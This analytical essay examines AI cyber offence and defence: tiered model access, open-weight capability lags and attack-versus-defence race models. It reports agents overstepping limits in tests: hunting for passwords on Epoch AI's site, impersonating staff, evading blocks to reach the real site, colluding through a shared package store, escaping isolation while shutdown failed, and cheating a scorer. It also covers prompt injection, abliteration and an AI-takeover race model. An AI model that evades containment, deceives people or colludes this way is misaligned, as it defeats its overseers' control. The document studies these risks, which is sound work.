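To study how agents respond to an impossible task, Trajectory Labs asked them for the official answers to ten nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The instructions repeatedly told them never to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that on October 20 about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's site for administrators' passwords and private test records, and that Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel through which they could write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some of them in the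 names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch AI had planted.

The two organisations moved the tests to a copy of the website, but on October 23 some agents realised it was a copy, worked out the real site's network address and went there. When Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses they were using, an agent found another. After Trajectory Labs blocked all direct connections, an agent fetched the site's public pages through an outside web-reading service. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on November 2. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted it had started them without Epoch AI's consent or enough protection. Epoch AI says the agents got no private data. It has not independently verified that they ran on Gemini.

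This case is important because the safeguards were on. Anthropic argues, perhaps correctly, that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did during testing. But filters that look for users asking for help with hacking could miss an agent that hacks when a user has asked it only for mathematics answers. Google's safeguards may also differ from Anthropic's. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Trajectory Labs informed Google, and that it is not known whether Google has improved its protections.

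A provider may fail to stop its model even if it notices the problem quickly. ynet describes an incident at OpenAI in which an agent got from an isolated environment onto the internet. The monitoring system detected this within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent carried on for more than two hours.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or fix it. A provider that blocks this work for everyone therefore blocks defenders too, as Hugging Face's responders discovered in July. The leading companies have addressed this with tiered access, giving different customers the same model with different safeguards.

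Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same Anthropic model, but Fable 5.1 is for ordinary customers and Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions and is for customers Anthropic has vetted. Their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shared a system card in June, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* calls Mythos 5 a restricted model.

OpenAI uses the name GPT-6 Astra for both tiers. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, while OpenAI planned to limit the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI says it will widen access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

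Google has taken a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon. Its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get the model "without cyber guardrails" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a Fairwind Program under trusted access.

GTG-1002 shows why these companies check who their customers are. Its operators got Claude's help partly by claiming to be security professionals, which a model has no good way to verify. An identity check before a company gets an account is much harder to defeat with a cover story. A state could still set up a genuine security firm or steal the login of a customer who has passed the checks. The thief would then have the best model on offer, with s at zero, at least until the provider noticed.

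### How long the head start lasts

Some vetted defenders also get a model before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme that gave selected defenders early access. The company said the model was too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Fable 5 went on general release in June, so the defenders had a head start of about two months.

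The model they were using improved during those two months. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on two simulated networks. It took over the first in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. A defender that had already checked its software with the April version would have had reason to check it again with the newer one.

OpenAI began supplying Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. Google's release order for Argon was the US government and trusted partners first, then paying software customers and subscribers to a $200-a-month plan, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*. Google announced the model on September 30, and GeekWeek dates its release to October 13. The government and partners therefore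 had a 13-day head start, unless they got access before the announcement.

Two weeks is little time to repair software flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, confirm it and report it to the software's maintainers, who then have to write and test a fix. Every organisation that uses the software must then install the fix. But vetted defenders keep their head start in hacking after general release, because the model ordinary customers get refuses much of that work. If the safeguards hold, the head start lasts until attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards.

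The published results are weak evidence of how much safer early access to Argon has made anyone. Google says Argon found a serious flaw that earlier models had missed in software used by hospitals around the world, and that the flaw could have exposed sensitive personal information. According to Hindustan Times, Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench v1, a benchmark for repairing security flaws, level with GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 and one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. By that measure, early access to Argon gave defenders almost nothing they couldn't get from Anthropic. A better measure of a head start would be how many serious flaws defenders fixed before attackers could exploit them.

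### Who faces a stronger adversary

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best public model is four months behind the internal frontier (L = 4) and that its safeguards set its hacking ability back another three months (s = 3). A vetted defender gets new models two months early and without those safeguards, so its lag is two months. An ordinary customer who doesn't try to get around the refusals has a lag of seven months. A defender who cannot use the leading hosted models relies on a model with a lag of ten months. The table gives the net gap for each, where a positive number means the attacker has the advantage.

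| Defender | Safeguards hold (A = 7) | Attacker evades them (A = 4) | Attacker has a vetted account (A = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted, with early access (D = 2) | −5 | −2 | 0 |
| Ordinary customer (D = 7) | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Shut out (D = 10) | 3 | 6 | 8 |

A vetted defender is never behind a misuser who relies on the same provider's models, but an ordinary customer can be, and stronger safeguards don't fix that. Raising s holds back attackers who can't evade the safeguards, but it holds back honest customers equally, so the gap in the first column stays at zero. Against an attacker who does evade them, the customer falls another month behind for every month added to s. A quick way to get vetted may help these customers more than a stricter filter.

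Some defenders will still be shut out. A $200-a-month subscription is cheap for a bank, but not for a volunteer who maintains a free software library, and a serious investigation, such as the one into the July attack, costs far more. Nationality may matter too, since Google's first outside users included the US government, and an American company has obvious reasons not to give an unrestricted hacking model to firms in a rival country. Wiz, one of the first defenders to use Argon, had no difficulty getting access because Google owns it, but small organisations may lack the staff or paperwork to pass a check designed for security companies.

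The maintainer whom the Mythos agent tried to deceive in July was this kind of defender. Open-source projects often depend on a few people, and a malicious change to one project can reach every company that uses its code. The attack failed because someone read the proposed change and didn't trust it. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of its cases.

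People without access still benefit from the work of those who have it. If Argon finds a flaw in hospital software and the manufacturer fixes it, a clinic without access to Argon is safer once it installs the update. This is a strong argument for giving the first access to whoever maintains the most widely used software. The provider's bans also protect people whatever model they use, and Anthropic warned organisations attacked by GTG-1002.

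It does less for the parts of a network that belong to one organisation alone. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords and reading credentials from an exposed page. A manufacturer's software update doesn't fix a weak password. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which is dangerous for organisations that are slow to install it. Those are likely to be the same organisations that couldn't get access.

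### Depending on the model family that may be the problem

Vetted defenders have an advantage because they use the same models as the attacker, or slightly newer ones. This mostly helps when the attacker is a human misusing a model. While GTG-1002 used some copies of Claude for its campaign, Anthropic used other copies extensively to analyse it. A defender who runs the attacker's model on their own software will also tend to find the same flaws the attacker would.

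If the model itself is misaligned, a defender who uses another copy of it may be relying on a system with the same misalignment. Agents have cooperated without authorisation in tests at OpenAI, AISI and Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs' agents used a shared store of software packages as a message board, much as OpenAI's had. In one of Trajectory Labs' later tests, on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the website, an agent posted a way past the restrictions and another used it to obtain credentials. This shows that two copies of a model can find each other and work together without being told to. But these agents had the same task, so their cooperation doesn't show that a defender's copy would side with an intruder against its own user.

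An intruder might succeed by deceiving the defender's copy of the model, even if that copy doesn't share the intruder's aims. The agents in AISI's tests planted hidden instructions where they expected other AI systems to read and follow them, and some of Trajectory Labs' agents posed as employees to persuade an AI assistant to reveal protected data. A model might be especially good at writing messages that fool closely related models, though no experiment described here has tested this.

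Giving defenders an unrestricted model also recreates some of the conditions in which models have gone out of bounds. Anthropic's and AISI's agents had no classifiers and could reach the internet, and a security team that uses Mythos 5.1 or the full version of Astra may give it similar freedom inside a real network. AISI has since found that Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with its classifiers off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A defender can reduce this risk by confining the model to named systems and monitoring it as it works, which is possible even with the filters against hacking switched off.

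The dependence is also practical. When AISI discovered what its agents had done, it disabled internal access to the most capable models within the hour. A security team that suspected its own model would have to do the same, probably in the middle of an attack. If it fell back on the model with a lag of 10 in the example above, it would lose eight months of capability.

A second supplier would reduce that loss. Argon, Astra and Grok 4.7 tied on the repair benchmark, which suggests that a defender could switch companies without giving up much skill, although models from different developers share many errors. The defender would have to arrange this in advance, since the second company is unlikely to finish vetting a new customer during the attack.

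## An open-weight model turned to attack

No provider can ban an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Filters, monitoring and bans work only while the developer controls access to the model, and it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pointed out in July 2026 that this loss is permanent. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month after release can delete the weights from its own website, but not the copies others have downloaded.

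The attacker normally has to accept a weaker model in return. In AISI's tests since 2023, the models best at hacking have consistently been closed. Frontier training is expensive, and companies that have paid for it usually want to charge for access. The leading US companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that many people believe Chinese labs owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of the labs deny it. If the belief is right, part of the lag is unavoidable, because a lab can't distill a model before it can query it.

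An attacker can run only as many copies as their hardware allows, which may not be many for the best models. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's configuration for running the model lists 64 or more AI chips. Smaller models are easier to run but further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. A swarm on hijacked home computers might therefore lag by up to a year, while a few copies on rented servers would lag by several months. Many companies also sell access to open-weight models on their own servers, so an attacker who loses one account can try another company.

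### How far behind open-weight models are

The most familiar estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and when Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

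The difference in scores fits the longer estimate better. The best open models were 8 ECI points behind on average, which is about six and a half months of progress at 14 to 15 points a year.

On cybersecurity, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and others for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also gave models ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines that requires a 32-step attack, which might take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older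 and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks its tests slightly underestimate them.

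AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag for one of the same models. In tests across five fields in April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found, as AISI did, that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity. Across all fields, though, it found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

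Other estimates are in the same range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, estimated a lag of 5.7 months by comparing how long human experts need for the hacking tasks that models can complete. In September, Mozilla used METR's time horizons to estimate a general lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, using a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Tom's Hardware suggested in late November that the general lag could reach nine months, because the US had made it harder for Chinese labs to rent chips abroad and American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is a journalist's projection,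 and nobody has yet measured a lag that long for the newest models.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models two months older, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI measured 90% for V4 Pro and 91% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test that involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can train towards public tests, and Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some testers may overstate the gap because they use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version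 of an open model. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's results.

The estimated lag also depends on how the months are counted. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and Epoch gives it an ECI score of 151.6. GPT-5, then eight months old, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, scored 153.5. The lag is therefore eight months counting from GPT-5, which K2.6 had overtaken, but five counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not yet matched. CAISI and AISI look for a comparable older model and count from its release, while Epoch counts from the last day before the frontier moved clearly ahead. But Epoch also averages over the months between open releases, when the best open model is getting older, which lengthens its estimate.

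Even an accurate lag in months doesn't show how much weaker the open model is. CAISI treats AI models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, released in the same month, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

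Hacking ability jumped in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so a lag of a few months now means a larger gap in that ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how large the gap had become by July, though it doesn't give the lag in months. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in The Last Ones, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 and well behind the best US models at 28.5. The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious result is the ability to run any code, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and K3 achieved on none.

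### Three defenders against the same model

The published lags compare open-weight models with the best public ones, which are themselves L months behind the internal frontier. Write o for the open-weight lag. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals, so the safeguards take almost nothing from a determined attacker, and the attacker's total lag is

A = L + o

A defender who uses the best public model without restrictions has D = L, so the net gap is −o. If the defender uses the same open-weight model as the attacker, the net gap is zero. If the defender still uses the model that led the public frontier a year ago, D = L + 12 and the net gap is 12 − o. The net gap does not depend on L in any of these cases.

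| Defender's model | o = 4 | o = 7 | o = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model | −4 | −7 | −9 |
| Same open-weight model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best public model of a year ago | 8 | 5 | 3 |

At every lag in the table, the attacker is weaker than the first defender, equal to the second and stronger than the third. If time horizons double every four months and o is 4, the attacker can handle tasks half as long as those the first defender can handle and four times as long as those the third can. A defender who uses a year-old open-weight model is 12 months behind the attacker, whatever the value of o.

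Epoch's scores give the same order. At the end of May 2026, an attacker with Kimi K2.6 (151.6) was about 8 points behind a defender with GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) and about 4 points ahead of one who still used OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3). Each score's uncertainty range is about ten points wide, so these gaps are rough.

A company could easily be in the third defender's position if it monitors its systems with an old model because it trusts the model's long record. The attacker can download each new open-weight release, so waiting would not help the company, though it might help against a stolen copy that nobody improves.

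### What narrows or reverses the lag

The first defender's advantage disappears if the best public model refuses the work. If safeguards cost a customer s months of ability, D becomes L + s and the net gap becomes

G = s − o

The attacker is ahead whenever s is greater than o. Hugging Face ran into refusals of this kind in July and used GLM-5.2 instead. That would have put it at best level with an attacker who had downloaded the same model.

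The same effect can make an open-weight model the attacker's best choice. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with versions of US models that ordinary customers can't get, with the outer filters switched off. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5. If the filters on the public version of GPT-5.5 block more than about 47% of what it could otherwise achieve, an attacker who can't evade them would get further with GLM-5.2. Neither CAISI nor AISI has published an estimate of s in months, so nobody can say how often this happens.

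GLM-5.2's safeguards did little to stop this kind of work. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI first gave it, even when the testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. It then worked through ten exploit-building tasks, with up to 300 turns each, without refusing once, so an attacker may only have to leave out the malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mostly those that involved taking software apart to see how it works, but retrying a few times got around this. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop any of the hacking in the joint tests. Where refusals hold, an attacker can edit the weights to suppress them, a technique called abliteration. CAISI didn't test models altered this way, so its results don't show whether the technique makes them less skilled.

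Retraining can improve a model's hacking quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes the company as saying that both have the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai. CAISI had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai tested its own model, and the two tests may have used different set-ups, but an increase this large is probably at least partly real. A criminal group with a few servers could hardly have done the same training, but it didn't have to, because Z.ai published the trained model.

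The gains were uneven. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws, slightly above Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But it solved only 130 of ExploitGym's attack-building tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. If these results hold up, the open-weight lag is close to zero for finding flaws but still substantial for exploiting them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason open models lag at exploitation. This is plausible because public models refuse much of this work and so provide few examples to copy.

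Better tools and instructions seem to help less. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and AISI's earlier work on a closed model's harness raised that model's cyber score by a similar amount.

Using more tokens on each task can help much more. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. It also found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, so five times the tokens were worth about ten months of progress, which is longer than the open-weight lag. An attacker willing to spend heavily could therefore outperform a defender with a better model but a small budget. However, this result is for a closed model, and an open one may gain less. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step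 11 and then stalled, although it had tokens left.

Low prices also let an attacker try more often. At list prices, a full run through The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs. Kimi K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, ten more would give it a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, an early failure might alert the victim and spoil later attempts.

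A November test suggests that the gap is now small for some attacks. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report from The Geek, says that the testing company Vals had models attempt two simulated break-ins to corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for the best cyber model that OpenAI supplies to trusted partners. An attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. These results are hard to reconcile with a lag of six or seven months, unless the tasks were easy enough for models from both generations to do well.

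### Real attacks and a close experiment

It is harder to show that a real attack used an open-weight model. When GTG-1002 misused Claude, Anthropic could read the requests and publish an account of them. No company has such records for a model on an attacker's own machines, so investigators have to infer the model from the traces it leaves. In July, Hugging Face couldn't tell from its logs whether its attacker was a hosted model or an open-weight one. The scarcity of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

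The wording of news reports can also mislead. In 2026, about 2,500 personnel records were stolen from an Asia-Pacific government, supposedly by a swarm of open-source agents. Even if that description is right, "open-source" may refer only to the software that directs the agents, which can call a hosted model as easily as an open-weight one. GTG-1002, for example, combined open-source hacking tools with Claude. The theft provides little evidence about open-weight models unless investigators can identify the model used.

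The same caution applies to "Black October", the name for the flood of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But a disclosure shows only that somebody found a flaw, and that person may have been a defender using a closed model. Lambert's best guess is that people behind the scenes have stepped up their efforts to patch the internet.

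The clearest evidence of what an open-weight attacker could do comes from an experiment on Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before Firefox users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model worked out what flaw each fix repaired and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer and steal saved passwords.

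A defender with a much better model can therefore reveal some of its discoveries to a weaker attacker by publishing fixes. Programmes such as Project Glasswing could make the problem worse for a time, since defenders who find more flaws also publish more fixes. Mozilla could remove much of the danger by delivering updates sooner, which wouldn't require a better model.

### An open-weight model with aims of its own

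An open-weight model could also be misaligned and act against a user who had assigned it ordinary work. It would start as far behind the frontier as the models in the cases above, but it would already be inside the user's systems, with whatever access the user had given it.

There is very little evidence that this has happened. The Manhattan Institute says that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on the user's identity, which would be a serious defect in a model that people use to build or defend software. But a model could learn to do this from its training data without pursuing any aim, and writing worse code for some users is far from planning an attack on them. Open-weight models have copied themselves between vulnerable machines in tests, but researchers had told them to.

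The agents that have gone out of bounds unprompted, at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, ran on closed models. This may partly reflect where people have looked. METR inspected companies whose best models are closed, and much of the other evidence comes from those companies' own records. Impossible tasks and an automated scorer led OpenAI's agents to cheat. An agent built on GLM-5.3 could just as easily face the same conditions, and its user might not keep transcripts.

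An outsider could also turn a user's model against them by planting instructions in an email or document that the model reads. CAISI tried 31 published attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the US models. The risk is greatest for a defender who uses the same open-weight model as the attacker, because the attacker can practise privately on an identical copy for as long as they like.

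Publishing the weights makes misalignment easier to study. Outside researchers can examine and retrain an open-weight model without needing the developer to grant access, so they may find a hidden flaw sooner. They could warn users and publish a corrected version, but every organisation would have to replace its own copy, and an attacker who found the flaw useful would keep the old one.

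## How much a capability gap matters to the outcome

The net gap measures how many months apart two models are, but it doesn't determine who wins. In July, Hugging Face had weaker models than its attackers and still shut them out, though only after they had taken private data. A defender with the weaker model can win if its defence is ready before the attack arrives, or if other advantages make up for the weaker model.

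### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this kind of contest as a race in a draft paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. They ask whether the first AI that seeks power for itself would eliminate its rivals or several such systems would survive. They define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place.

The attack time, AT, is how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack. The defence time, DT, is how long it needs to plan and complete a defence. The lag time, LT, is how much later the defender's development began. The attack succeeds if

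AT < LT + DT

A fourth parameter, the time an AI takes to become capable of attacking or defending at all, is the same for both sides, so it cancels out.

The simplest version assumes two AIs, one that can only attack and one that can only defend. Both know which is ahead and act as soon as they can, but neither sees what the other has decided. They can't bargain, and there is only one round. An attack succeeds if and only if the defence is unfinished.

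In one of the paper's examples, the attack time (AT) is 100, the defence time (DT) is 50 and the lag (LT) is 51. If the unit is days, the attack comes on day 100 and the defence isn't ready until day 101 (51 + 50), so the defender loses. The paper then supposes that compute is scarce and both sides need 50% longer. The attack now comes on day 150, but scarcity doesn't change the lag, so the defence is ready on day 126 (51 + 75) and the defender survives.

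In the first example, the defence finishes only one day late, so slowing both sides by just over 2% would let it finish first. But slowing both sides helps the defender only when defending takes less time than attacking. If the attack took 40 days instead of 100, the defence would be 61 days late, and if both took 50% longer, it would be 66 days late.

A defender with no lag still loses if defending takes longer than attacking, so equal models don't guarantee safety. A defender six months behind can still win if the attack takes a year to prepare and the defence takes three months. But real break-ins can take only hours, as in July, and a defender who starts work at the same moment as the attacker has little chance with any model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend giving the defence a head start by having engineers repair flaws in advance. With a head start of h days, the attacker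 wins only if AT < LT + DT − h. A two-day head start would have saved the defender in the first example.

The model is an imperfect fit for a human organisation with an old AI. This defender can start today, but its weaker model may work more slowly or miss things, so the capability gap lengthens DT as well as LT. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AI and humanity would look more like a conventional war, which their model doesn't naturally describe. The model's all-or-nothing outcomes are also unrealistic, since most of the July agents' actions failed and the agents tried again.

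In a later version of the model, the attacker weighs the risks before acting. It attacks if its chance of success is greater than (N − F) / (V − F), where V is the value it puts on winning, F the value of attacking and failing, and N the value of not attacking. If failing is no worse for it than not attacking (F = N), it attacks whenever it has any chance of success. Several defenders can lower that chance enough to deter an attacker that is stronger than each of them. An attacker with a 90% chance against each of ten rivals has only about a 35% chance of beating them all, if the results are independent. They won't be fully independent if the defenders' models share many errors, as Kim and colleagues found models do.

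### Whether defence needs the attacker's skills

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short forum post, argues that "we cannot build weak AI to defend against strong AI" because a defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against. Both have to understand programming, operating systems and networks, and search for flaws. Even a lopsided conflict contains evenly matched parts. For example, a guerrilla force and an occupying army fight very differently, but in each firefight both sides need to shoot well. The defender may also need skills that the attacker does not, such as tracking suspects.

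That conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. The post allows that the defender may need a higher or lower level of each capability than the attacker, so the defender could need the same kinds of skill but less of them. The post also describes its thesis as not well argued and possibly too strong.

The post gives one reason why the symmetry might fail. An attacker has to find a single flaw, while a defender has to make sure that none exists, and the defender can sometimes do this without finding the flaws one by one. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can rule out whole categories of flaw. A defender with such a proof doesn't need to anticipate the attacks it prevents, however capable the attacker is. But the proof covers only what the specification covers, and otto.barten and Martin list the scalability of formal verification among the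 main uncertainties in cyber defence.

### Many agents against a single model

Microsoft has published the best-known evidence that a good system can make up for a weaker model. In May 2026 it announced MDASH, a system in which more than 100 specialised AI agents search software for flaws. MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview came second with 83.1% and GPT-5.5 third with 81.8%, each running as a single model. MDASH solved about 81 more tasks than Mythos Preview.

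According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), the system first indexes the code and identifies where an attacker could get in. "Auditor" agents then look for suspected flaws, and a second group of agents argues for and against each one. The system then merges duplicates and tries to build an input that triggers each flaw. In Microsoft's interview *From research to reality*, lead researcher Taesoo Kim says that one debating agent imitates a defensive software developer who insists the program is working as intended, while another argues like someone who writes exploits. When they can't agree, later stages examine the finding more closely.

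In May, Microsoft said only that it had used "generally available models", which excludes Mythos Preview. In August, *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) described Microsoft's best existing combination as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex. These models probably produced the May score too, because Microsoft treated GPT-5.5 as a newer addition in a later comparison. If so, a group of older models beat both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. The releases were close together, with GPT-5.4 in March and the two newer models in April, but hacking ability jumped between them.

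The result has several weaknesses as evidence about defence. CyberGym supplies the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, so it tests whether a system can reproduce a known problem. The companies report their own scores, and GeekWire notes that nobody has independently verified them. Microsoft, which offers MDASH to customers, didn't report how GPT-5.4 performs alone or how much compute MDASH used, so outsiders can't tell how much of the score comes from the debating agents and how much from extra attempts.

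Later scores are harder to compare. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reports 96.5% for a rebuilt pipeline with the same models, but this counts any crash, including one caused by a flaw other than the task's. Microsoft doesn't say whether the May score used the same rule. For another version of MDASH, which uses a new small model alongside GPT-5.4, Suleyman and Gallot give 96% for any crash and 90.4% when at least one of the system's inputs must trigger a known flaw. That version scores 86.3% under the leaderboard's stricter rule, introduced in July, which allows one final input.

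That small model is evidence against the strongest version of the symmetry thesis. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that it scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, the attack-building test the July agents were taking. Yet it replaced 80% of the models in MDASH, and Suleyman and Gallot say it can handle up to 90% of the tasks, leaving the hardest to GPT-5.4. A model can apparently do most of the flaw-finding without being able to build a working attack. But Microsoft trained it to refuse offensive tasks, so the zeros may partly reflect refusals.

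Better models still helped with the hardest cases. The 96.5% version failed 52 tasks, and combinations that included GPT-5.5 solved between 19 and 23 of them, depending on which model built the triggering inputs. Some of those successes might have been luck, since Microsoft didn't report giving the older models a second attempt. Each combination left at least 29 tasks unsolved.

An attacker can also build a system of many agents, as GTG-1002 did with Claude. MDASH shows that a defender with a good system can outperform a better model in a simpler system. MDASH doesn't show what would happen if both sides had equally good systems, but the better model would presumably regain its advantage.

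### What else a weaker defender can use

A defender with more money can buy more attempts. MDASH grew out of a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, during which Taesoo Kim's team used over 100 billion tokens on a single OpenAI model. Cheap models let a defender buy more attempts for the same money. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests how well models find and patch flaws, the leading model in early November scored 80.36% at $3.66 per test. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.36% at $0.05, so a defender could run it about 73 times for the price of one run of the leading model. The open-weight Kimi K3 scored 75.24%.

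Repeated attempts find more flaws only if the attempts differ. A model that doesn't understand an unusual file format is likely to fail on it every time. MDASH varies its attempts by giving each specialised agent one kind of flaw to look for. Taesoo Kim says a general-purpose agent still finds more than half of the flaws, mostly shallow ones. He adds that conventional analysis tools can trace how data moves through a program much faster and more cheaply than a language model, so MDASH's agents use those too.

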